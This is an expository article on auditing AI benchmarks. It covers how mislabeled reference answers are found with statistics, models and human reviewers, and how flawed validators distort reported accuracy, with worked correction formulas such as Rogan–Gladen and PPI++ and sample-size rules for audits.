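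To test this assumption, experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from nearly every category. They found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. The algorithm helped find errors, since a flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to have a bad label. But there were eight times as many unflagged images, so they contained about 7,100 errors, or 70% of the total. Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6% to about 20%.

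More than half of the unflagged images counted as errors showed the labeled object along with another one. If only images without the labeled object count as errors, the overall error rate is about 9%, close to the 11% found in later relabeling.

### Questions that strong models get wrong

Land searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Here the test-takers were 114 AI models. The probability that a model of ability θ matches the reference answer is

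*c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* controls how sharply success rises with ability. The floor *c* allows for guessing, and the ceiling *d* is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model.

On a sound question, stronger models should match the reference answer more often. Land fitted a curve of match rate against model strength to each question twice, once with the rate approaching 1 as models get stronger and once with it approaching 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models match the reference answer less often, so the answer may be wrong. The method flagged 874 of 19,164 questions, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabeled.

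Land traced the wrong labels to three sources:

- **Mechanical labeling rules.** One benchmark paired short "good" responses with long "bad" ones. When the task was to write a program that finds the common elements of two lists, the "good" response merely restated the task in one sentence, while the "bad" one contained working code.
- **Errors copied from older benchmarks.** A calculus problem asks how far a hawk's falling prey travels, and the right answer is 209.1 meters. When the builders of MMLU-Pro made it a multiple-choice question, the key somehow became 198.7 meters, and a later benchmark, JudgeBench, copied the mistake.
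- **Questions with no single best answer.** One asks how viruses most commonly kill cells. The reference answer is that they make the cell destroy itself, but bursting the cell is also defensible.

Language models also helped measure the audit's success. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were faulty after reading other models' arguments for and against each one. Land reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, but the estimate that 3% of unflagged items have faulty labels relies on GPT-5.4's verdicts and may be too low. Even at 3%, the unflagged items would contain roughly 550 faulty labels, compared with about 700 among the flagged items.

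The method works only when some models match the reference answer and others miss it, so Land separately reviewed the 27 items on which every general-purpose model had disagreed with the reference answer. For 22 items the reference answer was wrong, and the other five had no clear best answer. A filter that keeps the questions models fail would have kept all 27. Most of these items were everyday tasks that strong models can do, such as giving a recipe. But when no model matches the reference answer on an obscure question, the question may just be hard.

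The same doubt applies to graduate-level science. The audit flagged six GPQA questions on which weak models had answered almost at random and strong models had settled on an answer other than the reference. Land counted all six as false alarms because no one available could judge them. The strong models may have chosen a plausible wrong option, or the reference answers may be wrong, and the pattern of responses fits either explanation.

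*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that agreement among models is often misleading. The audit flagged a question when at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked the flagged questions against authoritative security sources and found the key wrong for only 23.8% of them. Two people reviewed 50 of the cases and found two that GPT-5.4 had judged incorrectly and two that the evidence couldn't settle.

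### Which check catches which fault

The entries below are rough judgments based on the cases described so far, not measured rates.

| Fault | Model without search | Model with search | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Catches obvious gaps, such as missing units | Little better | Catches more, but people disagree about borderline cases |
| Second valid answer | Catches it only if the model thinks of the answer | Catches it if the search finds the answer | Good at judging a proposed answer, poor at thinking of one |
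| Stale fact | Misses changes after its training | Often catches it | Catches it if told to check dates |
| Invented citation | Often misses it | Can look it up | Can refute it within minutes |
| Wrong key | Catches it mainly on questions that models can answer | Also catches it if good sources contradict the key | Catches it with enough time and an independent source |
| Missing expertise | Gives a confident verdict anyway | Finds sources but may misread them | Only a specialist is likely to notice the error |

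A model without search is worst at catching invented citations, such as those UQ's validator accepted, and stale facts, because catching either requires looking something up. Ambiguity is difficult for any check to catch, and in DRBencher both the automated filter and the human annotators struggled with it.

Stale facts also differ from the other faults because the reference answer may have been right when people checked it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions with changeable answers in five older factual benchmarks. One reference answer from 2023 still gave China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of these reference answers differed from what an automated web search found. Models lost credit for up-to-date answers on 8% to 24% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

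The search made mistakes, so some of those answer keys may still be right. People reviewed 105 of its answers and found that about 90% matched the evidence it had retrieved, but they didn't test whether that evidence was correct.

Some errors take particular knowledge to catch. For *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, among others, to review suspicious questions. One Thai question asked how many nouns a passage contains. The right answer is seven, but the scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, so no option was correct. A reviewer would have to count the nouns in the Thai passage to notice the error.

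### The limits of human checks

Careful checking is slow. Northcutt and colleagues' experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, while the crowd workers spent five. Jain and colleagues spent an estimated 200 hours labeling about 5,000 programming comments, or a little over two minutes on each. Hard exam questions take far longer to check, which is why Humanity's Last Exam had a five-minute rule.

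People also disagree. The ImageNet experts reached the same verdict on 77% of the images and had to discuss the rest. In *MIRROR* (2026), which tests how accurately models assess their own limits, all five people agreed on 85.5% of 600 items. More reviewers don't necessarily find more faults. In Tang and Qu's experiment, going from one judge to five doubled the share of flags that were right, but the share of unsupported labels caught fell from 47% to 44%.

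Suggested answers can influence reviewers. The crowd workers who checked ImageNet saw the original label and an alternative proposed by the algorithm. They accepted the alternative for 25% of the flagged images, compared with 18% for the experts, who more often decided that neither label fit. *MIRROR*'s auditor avoided this influence by labeling items without seeing the automated scores.

Finally, a human checker may consult the same source as the question's author, as in SimpleQA. Truong and colleagues checked several factual subjects against public sources such as Wikipedia. This works well for school chemistry, but not for answers that came from Wikipedia.

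### What a mixed procedure gains

Reviewers with limited time can use models and statistics to pick out the questions most likely to be faulty. Truong and colleagues flagged questions on which models' results correlated poorly with their results on the rest of the benchmark, then had people review 50 from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 had real flaws. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed.

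A language model, o1, also served as a first reader of 100 GSM8K questions, and people confirmed 98% of the faults it reported. Of the roughly 30 faulty questions, about 28 involved the automated grader, which rejected "$7.00" when the key had "$7". One other question had a wrong reference answer, and one was ambiguous. The 98% figure is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because spotting that two prices are equal is much easier than finding a wrong date in an obscure biography.

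Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, because many are valid, and the valid ones are hard for models. People should also review a random sample of unflagged items so that the builder can estimate how many faults the first pass missed. Reviewing Northcutt and colleagues' sample of 1,000 unflagged images took about 37 hours of work, assuming two experts per image, and more than tripled their estimate of the error rate.

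Human labels can also correct a validator's pass rate. If people have measured its recall and false-pass rate on one set of answers, a builder can use its pass rate on another set to estimate the true accuracy there. Jain and colleagues did this for their 14 validators together, using expert labels for five models to estimate the share of valid comments from a sixth. They report a maximum error of 1.2 percentage points, but each test held out only one model, so this figure is an average over six tests. Without human labels, the error was 15.8 points.

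The correction assumes that a validator treats every model's mistakes alike. That was roughly true of these programming comments, but not of the mathematics answers in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

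## From error rates to what a reported score means

Jain and colleagues could estimate true accuracy from pass rates because they had measured how often their validators made each kind of mistake. The simplest way to do this is to turn the pass-rate equation around. With *q* for the pass rate and, as before, *a* for true accuracy, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-pass rate,

*q* = *ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)

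If every answer were wrong, the pass rate would be *f*. If every answer were right, it would be *r*. In between it rises in a straight line, so *q* = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*a*, and therefore

*a* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

If the validator with 80% recall and a 10% false-pass rate accepts 13.5% of a model's answers, the model's true accuracy is (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), for doctors who want to estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for language-model judges and assumes that *r* is larger than *f*. If the two were equal, the validator would accept correct and wrong answers at the same rate, so its pass rate would not depend on accuracy.

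The corrected rate can be very uncertain. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The test detects about 94% of infections and wrongly flags about 3% of uninfected people, so the corrected rate is 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the 3% comes from a study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

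Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also give a general formula for the true accuracy at which a validator's two kinds of error cancel out:

*f* / (1 − *r* + *f*)

A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones overstates the accuracy of any model that is right less than 75% of the time.

### A negative accuracy on UQ

The o3 pipeline that Nie and colleagues tested on Humanity's Last Exam accepted 22 of 64 correct answers (*r* = 34.4%) and 49 of 432 wrong ones (*f* = 11.3%). At these rates, its errors cancel when true accuracy is 14.7%, because it then accepts as many wrong answers as it rejects correct ones.

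On UQ the pipeline accepted 15% of o3-pro's answers, and the correction gives

(15.0 − 11.3) / (34.4 − 11.3) ≈ 16%

It accepted 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. For those, the same formula gives −28%.

No model can have a negative accuracy. A pass rate is a weighted average of *r* and *f*, so it must lie between them, but 5% is well below 11.3%, the lower of the two. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate means the error rates are incompatible with the observed result. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap is more than three standard errors. The pipeline must have been stricter on UQ than on the exam, so the exam's error rates can't be used there.

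The 16% for o3-pro comes from the same unsuitable error rates and looks more reasonable only because it is positive. It implies about 79 correct answers, and the pipeline would have accepted 27 of them. Then 36% of the accepted answers should be correct, but people confirmed only 9% of those they checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues set negative confidence interval limits to zero. That is sensible for small deviations, but a builder who replaced −28% with 0% would hide the best evidence that the method had failed.

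Even with suitable error rates, the estimate would be imprecise. The formula divides by *r* − *f*, which is only 0.23 for this pipeline, so each point of error in the pass rate becomes more than four points of error in the estimate. The standard error of the 16% estimate is about 10 points under Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, so the 95% interval is roughly 0% to 35%. If the false-pass rate for o3-pro's answers were 14% instead of 11.3%, the estimate would fall to 5%.

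A very lenient validator can have the same problem as a strict one. If it accepts 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, roughly like the validators Jain and colleagues tested, its *r* − *f* is 0.21.

### Bounds from the human checks

The human checks on UQ support a narrower claim that doesn't depend on the exam. People confirmed four of o3-pro's accepted answers and left 29 unchecked. Depending on how many of those 29 are right, the model has between four and 33 correct accepted answers, or 0.8% to 6.6% of the 500 questions. The same reasoning gives a range for each of the other models.

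| Model | Pass rate | Corrected with the exam's error rates | Correct and accepted, as a share of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 15.0% | 16% | 0.8% to 6.6% |
| o3 | 8.8% | −11% | 0.2% to 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | −28% | 0.6% to 3.6% |
| o4-mini | 5.0% | −28% | 0.4% to 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.2% | −40% | 0.2% to 1.4% |

These bounds assume only that the reviewers were right. They overlap too much to show which model did best, even though o3-pro's pass rate is three times Gemini's. They also leave out any correct answers that the validator rejected, so a model's true accuracy could be above its upper bound.

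People checked 46 of the 75 accepted o3-pro answers, but their selection was skewed toward wrong ones, so the four correct answers they found can't be extrapolated to all 75. If they had picked the 46 at random, finding four correct would imply, with 95% confidence, that between 4 and 12 of the 75 were correct, and the upper bound would be 2.4% instead of 6.6%.

### How far a wrong key can move a score

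Benchmarks with reference answers need a different calculation. Suppose a share *e* of the reference answers is wrong. Write *t* for the share of these questions on which a model gives the true answer, and so loses a point, and *m* for the share on which it matches the wrong key, and so gains one. Then

reported accuracy − true accuracy = *e*(*m* − *t*)

An answer can't be both true and equal to a wrong key, so *m* and *t* add up to at most 1. The reported accuracy therefore differs from the true accuracy by at most *e*.

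The difference is usually smaller. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of faults in SimpleQA. A model that gives the true answer to half of those questions and matches the wrong key on 5% of them scores 1.35 points too low. If the key's mistakes come from Wikipedia pages that the model has memorized, it might match 60% of the wrong keys and give the true answer to only 10% of those questions, which would make its score 1.5 points too high. On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by 8 to 12 points, less than half of the possible maximum, after a revision that changed about 26% of the text-only questions in ways that could affect a score.

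Marking a second valid answer wrong can only lower scores, because the reference answer is still right. If a question is ambiguous, nobody can determine the true accuracy until someone decides what the question means.

Wrong answer keys can distort a comparison between two models more than they distort one model's score. If a fraction *e* of the questions have wrong keys, the reported gap between two models can be off by as much as 2*e*. This happens when one model gives the true answer to all of those questions and loses *e*, while the other matches every wrong key and gains *e*. If neither model ever matches a wrong key, the gap can be off by at most *e*. Key errors therefore can't reverse the order of two models whose reported gap is larger than 2*e*. A gap smaller than *e* could have the wrong sign even if neither model matches a wrong key.

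The leading models are often closer than that. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 leads GPT-5.5 on BrowseComp by about four questions. Correcting four wrong reference answers would erase that lead if GPT-5.5 had given the true answer to all four and Claude Sonnet 5 to none.

A large *e* makes a ranking uncertain, but the ranking may still be right. The 15.4% disagreement rate that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam found is larger than the gap of about 10 points between the first and fifth models in Zhai and colleagues' comparison, yet the order of the models stayed the same after the revision. Most of the wrong answers in the key seem to have lowered the models' scores in similar ways. But the gaps did change, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 falling from 7.0 points to 4.9.

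### How deleting questions changes a score

A filter can raise a score even when every answer key is correct. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 sound questions correctly, and a validator then keeps 95% of the questions the model got right and 75% of those the model got wrong.

| | Before | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Answered incorrectly | 40 | 30 | 10 |
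| Accuracy | 60% | 65.5% | 23% |

The filter multiplies the odds of a correct answer (correct divided by incorrect) by 95/75, which raises them from 1.5 to 1.9 here. A failure screen lowers the odds. If it kept 75% of the questions the model got right and 95% of those it got wrong, accuracy would fall from 60% to 54.2%.

A second model that also answered 60% correctly, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the validator's choices, would lose 13% of both its correct and its wrong answers, so its score would stay at 60%. The filter would create a 5.5-point gap between two equally good models. Tang and Qu measured an effect of about this size on their Quebec French set.

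A reader who knows only how many questions a builder deleted can still bound a model's score on the remaining ones from its original score. If 13 of 100 questions are deleted, a model that originally scored 60% must now score between 54% (if it had answered all 13 correctly) and 69% (if it had answered all 13 wrong). If the builder also publishes scores on the deleted questions, readers can recover the original accuracy by averaging the scores on the remaining and deleted questions, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

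These calculations assume that the deleted questions were sound, which only an audit of them can show.

### How many items to check

A benchmark's builder can estimate its residual error rate by having people check a random sample of the items that passed. If a share *x* of *n* sampled items is faulty, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n*). At an error rate of about 10%, getting the margin down to five points requires checking about 140 items, and getting it down to two points requires about 860.

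This formula fails when the sample contains no faults, because it gives a margin of zero. The solution is to look for the highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time. If the true rate is *x*, the chance that *n* random items are all sound is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives *x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses the exact version to plan audits, and the same calculation gives these sample sizes:

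| To rule out an error rate above | Clean sample needed | Needed in each of ten subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 2% | 149 | 263 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

The last column is for a builder who wants 95% confidence that all ten subjects meet the target. With ten separate tests, there are ten chances to draw a clean sample by luck, so each test has to be stricter.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that ruling out very low error rates is practically impossible without an extremely large sample, but that benchmarks can usually tolerate such rates.

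*RealCompanion*, the conversation benchmark, reports that a manual check of 119 items found no defects, which gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on the defect rate. That limit applies only to the roughly 1,090 items that an automated auditor had not flagged, because the 119 were drawn from those, and up to 27 of them could still be defective. The auditor had flagged another 443 items. People found defects in half to three quarters of the flagged items they read, which suggests perhaps 220 to 330 defective items among the 443. The auditor could therefore have missed about a tenth of all defective items, even though at most 2.5% of the items it passed were defective.

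The error rate also remains very uncertain when a check finds only one fault. For *MisleadQA* (2026), a set of questions with misleading context, two annotators checked each of 150 items and confirmed one problem, a rate of 0.67%. By the same logic, the true rate could be as high as 3.1%. The sample was not proportional to the size of each part of the benchmark, so 0.67% may not represent the whole. The annotators also couldn't consult outside material, so they would probably have missed an answer that fit the supplied text but was false.

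The rule of three also requires the auditor to fix the sample size in advance. An auditor who draws a new sample of 59 whenever a fault turns up will eventually get a clean one, even if 5% of the items are faulty. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes this point and adds that items with a common origin can break the assumption of independence. Checking 50 of SimpleQA's questions about Colombian municipalities, for example, gives less information than checking 50 unrelated questions.

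Auditors who want to stop as soon as they have enough evidence can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often they look at the results. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. An older confidence sequence typically needed 4,021 checks. Theirs needed 603 because it predicts which groups of records are most uncertain, samples those more heavily, and adjusts for the uneven sampling. A benchmark could use the same method if, as in DRBencher, errors are more common in some subjects than in others.

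The rule of three also applies to answers that a validator rejected. In Nie and colleagues' small agreement study, people found no correct answers among 97 that the validator had rejected. If those were independent, at most 3% of such answers would be correct. That would allow up to 13 correct answers among o3-pro's 425 rejected ones and raise its upper bound from 6.6% to about 9%. But the 97 answers were to only 25 questions. Treating the answers as 25 independent observations raises the limit to 11%, and o3-pro's upper bound to about 16%. The study also did not include o3-pro, so o3-pro's true recall on UQ is still unknown.

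### Many automated verdicts and a few human ones

Checking a random sample of a model's answers, including those the validator rejected, gives a direct estimate of the model's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference is meant to make that estimate more precise by adding the validator's verdicts on the unchecked answers. In its simplest form, the estimate is the validator's pass rate on all answers minus the amount by which its pass rate on the sample exceeds the accuracy found by checking.

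Suppose a validator accepts 15% of 2,000 answers, and people check a random 200 of them. In that sample, the validator accepted 36 answers (18%) and people found 14 correct (7%). The validator overstated accuracy by 11 points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 15% − 11%, or 4%. The human checks alone would have given 7%. The corrected estimate is lower because the validator accepted a larger share of the sample than of the full set, so the sample probably also had a larger share of correct answers.

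With a weak validator, that adjustment is too large. A refined version, known as PPI++, gives the validator a weight λ:

estimate = human accuracy in the sample + λ × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate in the sample)

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an approximate formula for the best weight:

λ = *a*(1 − *a*)(*r* − *f*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

For UQ's pipeline on the exam, λ is about 0.21, which would make the estimate in the example 6.4%. As a validator gets worse, λ approaches zero and the method comes to rely on the human checks alone, whereas Rogan and Gladen's correction becomes very unstable. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two methods and found PPI++ more precise for yes-or-no verdicts.

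A poor validator adds little precision, however. One as weak as UQ's pipeline, even with unlimited automated verdicts, would add about as much as 5% more human checks. A good one adds far more. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. It agreed with the human labels on 61 of the 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of the 94 others. If the mix of pairs stayed the same, verdicts that accurate could add more precision than tripling the number of human checks.

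Rogan and Gladen's correction can be worse than using no validator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared two uses for a fixed number of human labels: measuring a judge's error rates, or checking a model's answers directly. If a judge is equally good with correct and wrong answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time before measuring its error rates can be the more precise option. None of the seven models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, was good enough, though one of the weaker models was good enough on an easier benchmark.

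### Labels borrowed from another model

Prediction-powered inference depends on where the human labels come from. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies audits assisted by language models, assumes that the labeled sample is representative and that the automated verifier behaves consistently. It doesn't fully account for mistakes in the human labels.

Borrowed labels usually violate the first assumption. On the exam, UQ's pipeline overstated accuracy by 1.4 points. Subtracting those 1.4 points from Gemini's 5% pass rate on UQ gives 3.6%, which is no better supported than −28%, although it looks plausible. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that a validator's average overstatement changes with the share of correct answers, even if its recall and false-pass rate stay the same. Rogan and Gladen's correction accounts for that change, but only if recall and the false-pass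 rate do stay the same.

Fiedler tested what happens when the judge's error rates differ between models. Mistral Large, a language model, judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen under each method, in percentage points.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.3 | +4.8 |
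| Uncorrected pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the judge was much worse at evaluating Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its *r* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Applying one set of error rates to both models turned a real lead of about 5 points for Gemma into an apparent deficit of 33, and the 95% interval, from −49 to −19, excluded the true value. With separate error rates, the interval included the true value but, at −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, and its interval of +6 to +24 also missed the true value.

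Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model before correcting any scores, and making weaker claims if those rates are high or differ between models. For a benchmark of hard-to-find questions, this means experts have to check a random sample of answers from every new model, work that the builders hoped to avoid by using a validator.

### Testing a validator against a faulty key

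All these corrections treat the human labels, or the answer key, as the truth. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines a test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall, using samples "known with certainty" to be positive. Nie and colleagues lacked that certainty, because they measured their validators against the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam.

If the exam's key is wrong and the validator accepts the true answer, the test counts that as a validator error. Suppose 15% of the keys behind the 496 exam answers were wrong, and models had given the true answer to a fifth of those questions. About 15 correct answers would then be labeled wrong. If the pipeline accepted a third of them, 5 of its 49 false passes would actually be correct. Its precision would be 38% instead of 31%, and the corrected estimate for o3-pro on UQ would rise from 16% to 19%.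 The estimate for Gemini would still be well below zero, so errors in the exam's key can't easily explain that impossible result.

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If 5 of the 22 accepted answers that match the key repeated an error in the key, precision would be only 24%. A validator that shares the contributor's misconception will accept such answers and be scored as correct.

Testing a check against another model's labels raises the same problem. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained a small grader to decide whether an answer matches a reference answer. They trained it on about a million labels from a larger model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, and tested it against labels from the same model. In a random sample, people agreed with Nemotron's labels 97.5% of the time. If the other 2.5% are wrong, a grader's measured accuracy can be off by up to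 2.5 points in either direction, and the gap between two graders by up to 5 points.

On SQuAD-v2, a reading test, the small grader scored 89.3%, while two much larger general-purpose models each scored 81.1%. Label errors could not explain this 8.2-point lead unless Nemotron was less reliable on that test than on average. On HotpotQA, another reading test, the small grader led the better of the two larger models by only 1.2 points. That lead could be due to its training, which taught it to reproduce Nemotron's judgments, including the mistaken ones. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report that testing against Nemotron's labels introduced no substantial bias.

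Audits can have this weakness too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a recheck of 40 verdicts on AI code reviews that found no disagreements. The paper warns against calling this verification, because the second checker was also a language model and might share the first one's errors. Finding no disagreements in 40 verdicts also rules out only disagreement rates above about 7%. For *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three people reviewed 400 pairs of cases drawn at random from 6,913 that had passed automated checks. They assumed the original labels were correct, so their audit could detect mistakes in the edited cases but not in the original labels.
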